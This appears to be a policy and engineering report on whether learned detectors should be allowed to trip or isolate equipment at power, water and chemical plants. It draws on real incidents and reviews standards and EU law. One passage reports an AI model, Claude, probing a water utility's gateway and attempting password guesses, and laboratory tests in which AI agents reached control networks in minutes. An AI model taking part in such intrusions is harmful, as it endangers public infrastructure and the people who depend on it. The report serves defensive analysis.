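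Closing a breaker can be more dangerous than opening it. A generator that keeps running on the disconnected side may drift out of step with the grid, and reconnecting it then puts severe stress on the machine. Peisert and colleagues cite a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory in which a simulated cyberattack repeatedly opened and closed the breakers of a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. The machine shook, smoked and threw off parts within three minutes. A relay with authority to reclose a breaker needs to check first that both sides are in step.

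Many trips at once are also harder to reverse. In 2015, attackers disconnected 30 substations of a Ukrainian distribution company for three hours, and staff had to operate switches by hand to restore power. One trip can lead to others, as it did in the 2025 Iberian blackout.

A settings change usually leaves customers connected, and software can reverse it without anyone visiting the site. In 2015, the manufacturer Enphase and a Hawaiian utility reprogrammed about 800,000 small inverters in one day. But a remote correction may depend on the same connection the attacker used, and restoring the settings does not repair equipment already damaged by the wrong voltage.

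A wrong inverter setting is also easier to overlook than a wrong trip. Customers notice a power cut immediately, whereas a badly shifted curve may have little effect until a sunny afternoon raises the voltage. Engineers could reduce this risk by making each change expire, so that the inverter returns to its default curve unless the agent renews the change. A tripped breaker cannot safely reclose on a timer, because a repair crew may be working on the line.

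## What mistaken automatic shutdowns have done at real sites

Fixed rules, ordinary software faults and intruders caused the incidents in this section, not learned detectors. The incidents show how an automatic stop can affect a plant, a power grid or a company, whatever ordered it, but not how often a learned detector would stop a plant by mistake. They also test the assumption behind many automatic protection designs that stopping is always the safe choice.

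### A software update at the Hatch nuclear plant

On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a business computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reports that this computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's control systems. The engineer did not know that the update synchronised data between the two systems. When the business computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system. Unit 2 then shut down automatically and stayed offline for 48 hours.

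According to Krebs, the missing data falsely registered in the safety systems as a drop in the reactor's cooling water. But the plant's same-day notification to the US nuclear regulator, in NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), describes a real drop. The reactor lost its feedwater, which replaces the water that boils off as steam, and shut down when the water level fell to 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark. Emergency pumps started at 35 inches below zero. The level fell to about 60 inches below zero, still about 90 inches above the top of the fuel, before the pumps restored it.

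Plant staff did not yet know why the feedwater had stopped. The two accounts are consistent if the reset data led the control system to cut off the feedwater and the safety system then responded correctly. In that case, the mistake occurred in ordinary control and made the trip necessary. A learned detector could also make a trip necessary by wrongly isolating a controller or replacing a reading.

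Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, said the emergency systems had worked as designed and the plant was never in danger. Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant, told Krebs that replacement power after such a shutdown costs a utility about $1 million a day. At that rate, Hatch's shutdown would have cost about $2 million. Weiss was more concerned that every automatic shutdown relies on the safety systems to work. At Hatch, one emergency cooling system delivered an unsteady flow until operators took manual control.

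### Avoidable trips at other reactors

Hatch's stop was safe but costly, and other plants have had similar stops. In *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012) counted 383 reactor trips at US nuclear plants between January 2007 and July 2012. They judged that a better system or process might have prevented 96 of them. A reactor typically needs about two days to return to service, so those 96 trips led to roughly 190 days of lost production, or $190 million at Weiss's rate.

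The reactor protection system itself caused 16 of the 96 trips, 15 of them during testing or maintenance. The system normally trips the reactor only if at least two of its three or four measurement channels signal a trip. But during a test, technicians often put one channel into its tripped state, and a single false signal from another channel can then trip the reactor. Half of the 16 trips involved both such a test and a failed component.

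Requiring two channels to agree also fails if one disturbance affects both. In an incident described in a report held by the NRC, staff reconnected a pressure transmitter and disturbed the fluid in a sensing line that it shared with two water-level transmitters. Both then showed a false low level, and the reactor shut down. Two learned detectors that share sensors or training recordings could likewise make the same mistake at the same time.

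Quinn and colleagues recommend giving reactors a milder response where possible. Some designs can quickly reduce power when the turbine suddenly loses its load, if they can get rid of enough steam. Reconfiguring the reactor in this way instead of tripping it avoids the two-day outage and keeps the plant available to the grid.

### Triton and the trip that looked like a fault

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. NTI's *Cyberattacks on Nuclear Power Plants* points out that their malware, known as Triton or TRISIS, targets a type of safety controller also used in nuclear plants.

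The attackers took over a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Each controller runs its program on three processors and checks that the three agree. While the attackers were trying to install their own code, this check failed, and the controllers shut down the process as designed. The security company FireEye, which investigated, concluded that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced charges against an employee of a Russian defence research institute. It attributes two emergency shutdowns to the malware.

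The first shutdown came in June 2017. Staff and the controllers' manufacturer thought it was an equipment fault, and the plant restarted with the attackers still inside its network. Investigators found the malware only after the second shutdown, on 4 August. If the malware had worked, it could have silently disabled the protection against an explosion or a toxic release.

Both trips were justified because the controllers' own programs were no longer trustworthy, though the trips looked false from the process alone because no dangerous pressure or temperature had caused them. The June trip gave the plant time to investigate, but it restarted before anyone had found the cause.

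This mistake is easier to make at a plant where false trips are common. If only one trip in 333 is real, as in the earlier calculation without clustering, staff have good reason to assume a trip is false and restart quickly. A learned detector makes diagnosis harder if its output doesn't show why it tripped. It should at least save the readings that led to the trip, so that investigators can examine them before the restart.

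### Dangers of standing still and starting again

A stopped plant can still contain heat, pressure and fuel. In February 2015, the control system at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, responded to heavy vibration in one machine by putting a large processing unit into a standby state called Safe Park. Two days later, part of the unit exploded. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a worn valve had failed to keep hydrocarbons out of the section of the unit that contained air. When operators reduced a flow of steam to allow maintenance, hydrocarbons leaked through the unit and reached a source of sparks.

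The vibration at Torrance was real, so this was not a false trip. But the explosion shows that standby is safe only if the valves and procedures that maintain it work, and normal production may never test them. A detector that puts a unit into standby by mistake exposes the plant to the same weaknesses.

Every false trip forces a restart, which has its own hazards because temperatures, levels and flows all change at once and operators do more by hand. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after a planned maintenance shutdown and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A level instrument misled them by showing the level falling. The liquid escaped and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

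The extra restarts can cancel out a detector's benefit. Suppose an attack would cause a serious accident once in 100 years, and the detector prevents 95% of such accidents. It then prevents 0.0095 accidents a year. If it also causes two false trips a year, and *r* is the probability that a restart leads to a serious accident, the detector reduces the total number of accidents only if

2*r* < 0.0095, so *r* < 0.48%.

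If more than about one restart in 210 ends in a serious accident, the plant is safer without the detector's trips. A well-run plant should have a far lower accident rate than that, but the margin shrinks with each additional false trip.

Stopping a control computer does not necessarily stop the process it controls. Krebs recalls that a petrol pipeline ruptured near Bellingham, Washington, in 1999, killing three young people. A computer failure had locked out the control room shortly before, so technicians could not relieve the pressure. Designs that reset or isolate computers to remove an attacker, as the learned agents described earlier do, could cause a similar loss of control.

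### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. A 49-member panel investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's summary of the findings (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations and poor voltage control. Protective disconnections of generators played a central part.

Some of these generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage rose and pushed other generators towards their own trip limits. The loss of generation also left some transmission lines carrying less power, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage further. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

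| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts (MW) trip in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW trips across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The sequence took 24 seconds. The three groups of generators produced about 2,000 MW, but the blackout cut off 25,638 MW of load in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. Restoring supply took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. Power Peak Digest reports that some early attempts to restart power stations without outside electricity failed, and that certain lines tripped repeatedly. The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* describes paralysed cities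 and people stranded on trains. ENTSO-E's chair said nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack.

Some of the generators disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Spain let its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid reach 435 kV at times, while most of Europe stays below 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left a margin of at most 5 kV. Power Magazine reports that some had protection set below these limits, and that some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings did not follow the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

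Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel's interim findings left most of the trips in the third group unexplained. The final report describes the sequence as a cascade of disconnections caused by high voltage, but does not assign liability. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

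Disconnecting was a reasonable precaution for each generator, since high voltage can damage equipment, but each disconnection made the grid's voltage problem worse. The owner of a single solar plant could not have discovered this by testing the plant's protection in isolation.

A learned detector could repeat the error and make it harder to find. If it learned normal voltage from one plant's records, it might treat a rare high voltage as abnormal and trip the plant just when the grid needed it to stay connected. The panel could compare the generators' numerical settings with the rules, but a neural network has no such setting, so inspectors would have to rely on tests. A simpler safeguard is logic that blocks the detector's trip while the voltage is within the range the generator must withstand.

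Both countries' defence plans also automatically disconnected customers. This is the right response when the grid has too little generation, but it can raise the voltage because customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power. ENTSO-E concluded that these plans could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage and recommended updating them.

The blackout is also evidence for automating some grid controls. Operators in Spain manually switched shunt reactors, large coils that also absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators did not have time to connect the rest. An automatic switch could have connected it within seconds, although a fixed voltage limit, rather than a learned detector, might have been enough to trigger the switch.

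### Many identical protections acting together

Protections that are individually reliable can still be dangerous as a group if they fail at the same time. Suppose a vendor installs the same detector at 100 power plants of 20 MW each, and each plant has one false trip every ten years. If the errors are independent, the grid loses 20 MW about ten times a year, which it can easily absorb. If a shared cause always trips all the plants together, the grid loses the full 2,000 MW in a single event every ten years.

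In both cases, an average of 200 MW of capacity trips each year, and each owner records one false trip in ten years. Someone would see the difference only by comparing the times of the trips. In the shared case, the sudden loss is about as large as the combined loss from the three groups of generators that tripped in Spain.

A voltage rise, a network fault or a software update can make several devices fail together. Krebs describes a network fault at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in August 2006. A flood of data on the plant's network locked up the controllers of two of a reactor's water pumps. Both pumps failed, and the reactor shut down.

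The largest recent shared software fault came from the security company CrowdStrike. Its Falcon program runs in the Windows kernel, the part of the operating system with the most access to the computer, to detect attacks. Falcon uses machine learning, but a conventional configuration file caused the failure.

CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to help Falcon recognise a new kind of attack. A rule in the file used 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows halted the computer. Windows is designed to halt after such an error because continuing could corrupt data. Many computers then loaded the same file as they restarted and crashed again.

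CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair computers that could no longer start normally. Staff had to remove the file from many of them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems they relied on. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

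In its analysis of the cause, CrowdStrike found that its tests had missed the error because the test rules accepted anything as the 21st value. It had also sent this type of file to all customers at once. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive such files.

Such an outage would not necessarily stop an industrial plant, because PLCs do not usually run Windows. Operator stations often do, so staff could lose their view of a process that is still running. A faulty update to a learned detector with authority to trip equipment could stop the plant itself, along with every other plant that had installed the same version.

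Staged releases reduce this danger. A vendor could update one plant first, wait through several operating modes and then update the others. A plant with two redundant controllers could keep the old version on one of them until the new version has run reliably on the other. However, plants that are still waiting lack protection against the attack that prompted the update. Staging also doesn't help with a flaw that every version shares. For example, a thousand detectors trained on the same data may run without trouble for years and then all misclassify the same grid disturbance.

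## What standards, official guidance and law allow

None of the main texts on learned components flatly bans them from stopping or changing an industrial process. These texts are less precise than Spain's grid rules, which set exact voltages that a generator's protection had to tolerate. Guidance from government agencies is usually advisory. Technical standards bind a company when a law, a regulator or a contract adopts them. EU regulations bind companies directly, but most of the relevant provisions do not yet apply as of December 2026.

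### Advice from nine security agencies

The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology comes from three US agencies, including CISA, and one each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies state in a disclaimer that following the guidance is voluntary.

The agencies' firmest advice on authority is that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". LLMs are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The agencies argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information. Invented information is mainly a problem with language models. The phrase "such as LLMs" leaves it unclear whether the advice also covers other kinds of AI, such as a small model that classifies motor vibration.

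The wording for machine learning in general is milder. The agencies advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend limiting, rather than prohibiting, AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. They also describe PLCs that already run small trained models to detect anomalies and keep equipment in a known safe state, and they expect software safety thresholds to shift from set points towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience.

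Owners who give AI such a role should have a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch. The agencies also want operators to know how false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, the comparison that gave one real trip in 333 earlier in this report. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which would make the manual fallback less useful when the plant needs it.

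The agencies recommend designs that push data out of the plant to a separate AI system without giving that system lasting access to the plant. This works well for a passive detector, but one that trips equipment needs a way to send commands to it. The owner must therefore run the detector inside the plant's own network or open the kind of connection the agencies want to avoid.

### Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

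IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. According to slides from ISA SafeSec (2024), an industry event, each function of a safety instrumented system must meet a safety integrity level (SIL), which engineers derive by analysing hazards and risks. For a function that the plant rarely needs, such as an emergency trip, the SIL limits how often the function may fail when needed.

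The software part of the standard, from 2010, rates design techniques at each level. Two of them are "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration", which have the same ratings:

| Level | Permitted chance of failing when needed | Rating of both techniques |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | No recommendation for or against |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Not recommended |
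| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Not recommended |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Not recommended |

Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, sums this up as advice against using AI above SIL 1. "Not recommended" means that developers who use the technique have to justify it and get the safety assessor's agreement, so *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* overstates the restriction when it finds that the standard seems mostly to forbid AI in such systems. The entry on AI concerns fault correction, so applying it to a neural network that decides when to trip a reactor is an interpretation, though a natural one. IEC (2025) has issued a draft revision of the part that defines the standard's terms, and the software table may change as well.

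In this standard, dynamic reconfiguration means moving a system's functions to working hardware after a failure. The Grenoble group's response controller does something very similar when it moves programs off a compromised PLC. Digital Ghost changes the controller's inputs but doesn't move its programs, so the entry fits it less well.

In simulation, the relay of Wu and colleagues missed 0.32% of faults, which is within the range for SIL 2, and GE's compressor detector missed about 7% of attacks in new runs, which is within the range for SIL 1. Neither figure is enough to earn a level, because the limit on failures covers the whole function, including the sensor and the breaker, and developers also have to show that they controlled errors in the design. Supporting SIL 3 with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 3,000 realistic demands in a row without a failure. Even that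 would be weak evidence of protection against attacks, because an attacker can look for a case that the tests left out.

The levels also limit only missed trips. A detector that tripped the plant every hour would rarely fail when needed, but it would make the plant impossible to run. Under IEC 61511, designers separately specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips.

These restrictions apply only to functions that the plant relies on for safety. The table does not apply to a learned detector if the owner keeps a conventional safety system, installs the detector outside it and claims no risk reduction from the detector. The hazard analysis must still include the detector's errors as possible causes of an accident.

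### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, deals with AI more directly. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It classes each use by how the AI relates to the safety function:

- *A1*: The AI is part of the safety system and can make its decisions automatically. A learned detector that trips the reactor as part of the safety instrumented system belongs here.
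- *A2*: The AI is part of the safety system but cannot make its decisions. It might check whether a sensor is healthy, for example.
- *B1 and B2*: Engineers use AI only while developing the safety system. The two levels again differ in whether automated decisions are possible.
- *C*: The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making the safety system act more often.
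- *D*: The AI cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two well enough.

TR 5469 also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but other methods can supply the missing evidence. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. MinMax, which uses two numbers per sensor, could plausibly be in Class I, while developers of a large neural network would have to argue for Class II.

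Most of the designs in the earlier sections would be at level C if the plant also has a separate safety system. This is a less demanding position than A1, but it is not harmless. Suppose a detector's wrong estimates push the reactor towards its pressure limit twice a year, and the safety system fails once in 1,000 demands. The detector then adds

2 × 0.001 = 0.002 accidents a year,

or one in 500 years. An owner who tolerates one such accident in 10,000 years could not accept this, even though the detector has no part in the safety function.

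TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information rather than requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, has the same main title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, but is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, "Requirements", as a new project in May 2024. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. TS 22440 does not appear to have been published by December 2026. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, it will include general considerations on how security threats can affect safety, which matters for a detector that an attacker may try to deceive.

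### Essential functions in IEC 62443

The requirements of IEC 62443, the series on industrial cybersecurity, are the same whether or not a detector is learned. Part 3-3, which covers the security of whole control systems, has a basic rule that security measures must not adversely affect the essential functions of a high-availability system unless a risk assessment supports doing so.

Essential functions are those that maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. They include safety instrumented functions, process control, and the operator's ability to see and command the process. The rule therefore covers loss of control and loss of the operator's view, the main harms from wrongful isolation.

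Several more specific requirements follow from the rule. One is that essential functions must continue when the boundary around a network zone closes and isolates it. Before engineers let a detector isolate a zone, they need to check that the controllers inside can run the process without outside connections. The standard also requires outputs to go to a predetermined state if an attack makes normal operation impossible. In the tank example, engineers would need to choose a fallback position for the inlet valve in advance.

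The exception for a risk assessment matters most for trips, because a trip stops the equipment whose availability the rule protects but may also prevent an explosion. Under the standard, it is up to the owner to show that the benefit justifies the harm, and the owner can hardly do that without knowing how often the detector trips by mistake.

### Critical infrastructure under the EU's AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, lists as "high-risk" any AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Draft official guidelines, as summarised in the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, also require the operator to be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under another EU law. The same detector could therefore be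 high-risk at one waterworks and not at another.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026. It clarified the definition of a safety component, which now covers a component that meets either of two tests:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

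The amendment also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, providers will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records, and design for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The act's oversight rules require that people can monitor the system and stop it, but they don't require people to approve each action, so an automatic trip remains possible. For critical infrastructure, the provider can do the conformity assessment itself, without an independent body.

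Under recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. If this excluded every detector of cyberattacks, the designs with the most authority could fall outside the rules.

The European Commission's examples suggest a narrower exclusion. Its *Critical Infrastructure* excludes a system that monitors an electricity grid's network traffic and alerts security staff, and describes that system as independent of the technology that controls the grid. A detector that can trip a pump is part of the technology that controls the pump. If its supplier also sells it as protection against physical damage, its purpose is no longer solely cybersecurity. The recital therefore probably does not exclude it.

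The case is less clear for a system that only blocks messages. Its supplier can plausibly describe its purpose as stopping intruders, although wrongly blocking a command can cause a tank to overflow. The supplier defines the intended purpose in its instructions, technical documents and sales material, so two suppliers could classify nearly identical products differently. A recital also cannot override the articles of a law, and the second part of the definition depends on the consequences of failure, not the system's purpose. The Court of Justice, which has final authority over the law's interpretation, does not appear to have ruled on the question.

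The examples also show how much a system's level of authority matters. The European Commission excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, because it does not act on its own and a wrong warning would not cause an outage. However, the Commission includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdown procedures, and excludes another where a human operator checks the anomalies it detects. It is unclear where an ordinary alarm would belong. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reads the draft guidelines as meaning that human involvement alone does not keep a system out of the high-risk group. Requiring an operator to confirm each trip may therefore not change the classification.

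### Detectors inside pressure equipment and machines

The AI Act also classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate and that needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives an example close to the chemical reactor, in which AI is meant to predict runaway pressure in pressure equipment and trigger a shutdown. Another example is a system that monitors gas concentrations in explosive atmospheres and commands a shutdown. The requirements for such products apply from 2 August 2028.

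The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits recital 55 to critical infrastructure. In a regulated product, a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. The Commission counts false positives, drift and timing errors as failures, and danger can arise when AI puts a product into an unsafe state or blocks a protective response. These resemble the wrong and mistimed actions in the STPA-Sec analysis. Purely financial loss does not count, so a false trip whose only effect is lost production would not meet this test, although it can count as a loss in STPA-Sec.

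These guidelines are also not binding, as the European Commission notes in the general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

Machines follow a separate path. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. An independent body has to assess these before sale. The regulation also contains requirements for the design of the machine's control system:

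- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine's learning nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.
- The machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
- The system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
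- The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the risks call for it.

The limits on learning work much like limiting logic, and a record of decisions could have helped staff to investigate the first Triton shutdown.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps adjusting itself to live readings clearly fits the term. Lawyers could argue either way about a detector whose parameters the manufacturer freezes before sale, because machine learning produced its behaviour but that behaviour no longer evolves. The interpretation determines whether the detector is on the list of components that always require an independent assessment.

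The 2026 amendment also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. According to the law firm Cooley, manufacturers would otherwise have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council require the European Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body for occupational safety in standards, describes the move as a late and long-contested change. The rules on self-evolving components will apply without these additions for about 18 months from January 2027.

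### One pump detector under each text

Suppose an EU waterworks that is a critical entity installs a learned detector on a large motor-driven pump. The detector monitors pump vibration, motor current and network commands. When it classifies the state as abnormal, it opens the motor's breaker without operator approval. The supplier sells the detector separately from the pump and intends it to stop faults and attacks from breaking the pump and injuring staff. The detector's parameters were frozen by the supplier after training, and the plant has a separate safety instrumented system.

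| Text | Force in December 2026 | Classification of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from CISA and others | Advice | Active control without a human in the loop, which owners should limit and back up with conventional or manual control |
| IEC 61508 | Standard | Outside the restrictions on AI if the plant does not rely on it for safety. Otherwise not recommended from SIL 2 upwards |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information | Level C, or A1 if it becomes part of the safety function |
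| IEC 62443-3-3 | Standard | A security measure that can impair an essential function, so the owner needs a risk assessment that supports it |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Law, with requirements from 2 December 2027 | Probably a high-risk safety component, because it directly protects the pump and staff |
| Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Probably a safety component. Whether it always needs an independent assessment depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" |

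The EU's AI Act and machinery law may both apply to this detector. The amended AI Act specifies which assessment procedure to follow when a high-risk system falls under both Annex III and certain product laws. The machinery law is no longer one of those product laws, so the supplier cannot rely on that rule.

If the detector could only raise an alarm, the advice on active control would no longer apply, and the supplier would have a good argument, based on the European Commission's examples, that the detector is not high-risk. If it were part of the safety instrumented system, the strictest reading of IEC 61508 would apply. If it continued to learn after installation, its behaviour would clearly count as "self-evolving" and the independent assessment would be required.

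The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to a system already in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The European Parliament and Council explain that further units of the same type and model can also remain exempt while the design is unchanged, but they do not mention retraining. A supplier that retrains its detector every year and changes nothing else therefore cannot tell from their explanation whether the first update ends the exemption.

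## The argument over giving learned components this authority

The rules largely let plant owners decide what a learned detector may do, and their advisers disagree about how much to allow. Some think detectors should only make recommendations. Others would let them act within limits enforced by simpler logic. Those who would go furthest want detectors to act without waiting for a person, because attacks now move too fast for a person to respond in time.

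### Who holds each position

CISA and its partner agencies come closest to the advise-only position. They advise limiting active control without a human in the loop and write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". CSO Online's *Why your AI strategy stops where the PLC starts* (2026), a practitioner's account, warns that an automated command to isolate a computer in a plant is "often indistinguishable from a denial-of-service attack". In a simulation at a car-industry supplier, the writer watched response software isolate a critical PLC. The speed thrilled the IT lead, but the plant manager realised that a real stop would have cost a six-figure sum per hour.

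Wayne Cantrell of Siemens takes the middle position in *Cyber-Physical Protection Platforms Safeguard Critical Operations* (2021). He proposes that detectors pass each threat, with a priority, to a PLC that follows a checklist written for that plant. The PLC puts equipment into a protected state that is "not necessarily 'off'". If an intruder raises a chemical dose at a waterworks, the pump locks at its last acceptable dose. At a power station, the breakers switch to local control, so staff can still operate them from the front panels but malware cannot do so over the network.

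Siemens sells such a system, SIBERprotect. Cantrell reports that it could have cut one factory's recovery time after a 2017 ransomware attack from 2,000 hours to eight, but this is an estimate made afterwards, not a test result.

The clearest call for detectors to act alone comes from a personal blog, *Machine Vs Machine* (2026), which advocates automated responses "inside the control loop" and "without human approval delays". Companies that sell automatic defence make similar arguments. Darktrace's *The age of algorithms* promotes "machine-speed defenses", and ColorTokens warns that AI-run attacks spread within minutes, before people can react. The subtitle of Azzaro and Mohammed's *Agentic Threat-Informed Defense for Secure Operational Control (TIDSOC)* (2026) calls AI-run defence of control systems "an imperative". Mohammed works for PromAItheon ICSec, a company in this field.

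The last two positions are closer than they sound. *Machine Vs Machine* still calls for people to set "intent and boundaries", and Darktrace's *What is OT and ICS?* describes a response that cuts off only a device's abnormal behaviour. Cantrell's PLC also acts without approval. The main practical questions are whether logic outside the learned system enforces the boundaries, and whether the system may keep adapting after engineers have approved it.

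### What faster attacks change

An attacker has to reach the controllers before harming the process, and AI mostly speeds up this first stage. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) reports that some earlier attackers spent as long as seven months inside a target before they struck. The consulting firm Booz Allen has since tested AI models in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models got from a compromised perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes and met every objective in eight scenarios.

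Real attackers have achieved less. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in early 2026. The attacker's AI model, Claude, identified a gateway to the plant's systems within hours, but its password guesses failed. Dragos, which sells industrial security, had not seen AI autonomously disrupt a plant in a real attack.

Later that year, an attack framework built on open-source AI agents broke into at least seven energy companies and stole data and credentials, according to the Chinese trade report *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (CBINEWS, 2026). In August, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at PLCs in the United States. The issuing agencies judged that the attackers were still exploring targets and preparing for later disruption.

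How long the second stage takes depends on the process:

| Process under attack | Time to harm | Time for a person to investigate? | A simple automatic protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloaded generator at full magnetising current | 12 seconds | No | A relay with a fixed limit |
| Water tank at 9,000 litres with its inlet valve held open | 50 seconds | Hardly | A float switch that closes the valve |
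| Acid dosing with a forged pH reading | Under 3 minutes in the fastest case | Hardly | A separate pH meter that stops the pump |
| Chemical reactor with a halved pressure reading | About 13 hours | Yes | A pressure trip in the safety system |

Faster intrusions give staff less warning time. If an intruder needs 16 minutes instead of months to reach the controllers, an operator who takes two hours to investigate an alarm will be too late to keep the intruder out. The speed of the intrusion does not change how quickly the reactor's pressure rises, however, and the generator needed automatic protection before AI-run attacks existed.

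The link between the office network and the plant is the best candidate for automatic isolation. If engineers have built the plant to run without that link and the operators keep their own view of the process, cutting it on a false alarm does little harm.

AI may also help attackers choose processes that leave little time to respond. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a lack of engineering knowledge, rather than a lack of access, has kept most attackers from doing physical damage. AI models can increasingly supply that knowledge.

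Still, the need for speed is often overstated. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, describes response times shrinking from weeks to days and from days to hours, which in many cases leaves time for a person to respond. Darktrace's *How Conti ransomware took down operational technology* argues that automatic response would have stopped one attack early, but concedes that "mere human attention" would have been enough. Darktrace's software had shown signs of the intrusion for a month, but nobody was monitoring it.

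Much of the official advice can also be followed without giving detectors new authority. The NSA and its partners tell owners to take PLCs off the internet, install security updates and monitor traffic. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) recommends fixing known flaws and weak configurations, because AI hacking tools target them.

### Whether human approval helps

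Approval can remove many false trips if the operator can tell false alarms from real ones. Take the earlier calculation without clustering, in which one alarm in 333 is real. Suppose the operator approves 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones. Out of every 333 alarms, approval then lets through

0.9 real trips and 33.2 false ones.

It prevents nine in ten false trips, but also one in ten real ones. Even so, fewer than 3% of the remaining trips are real.

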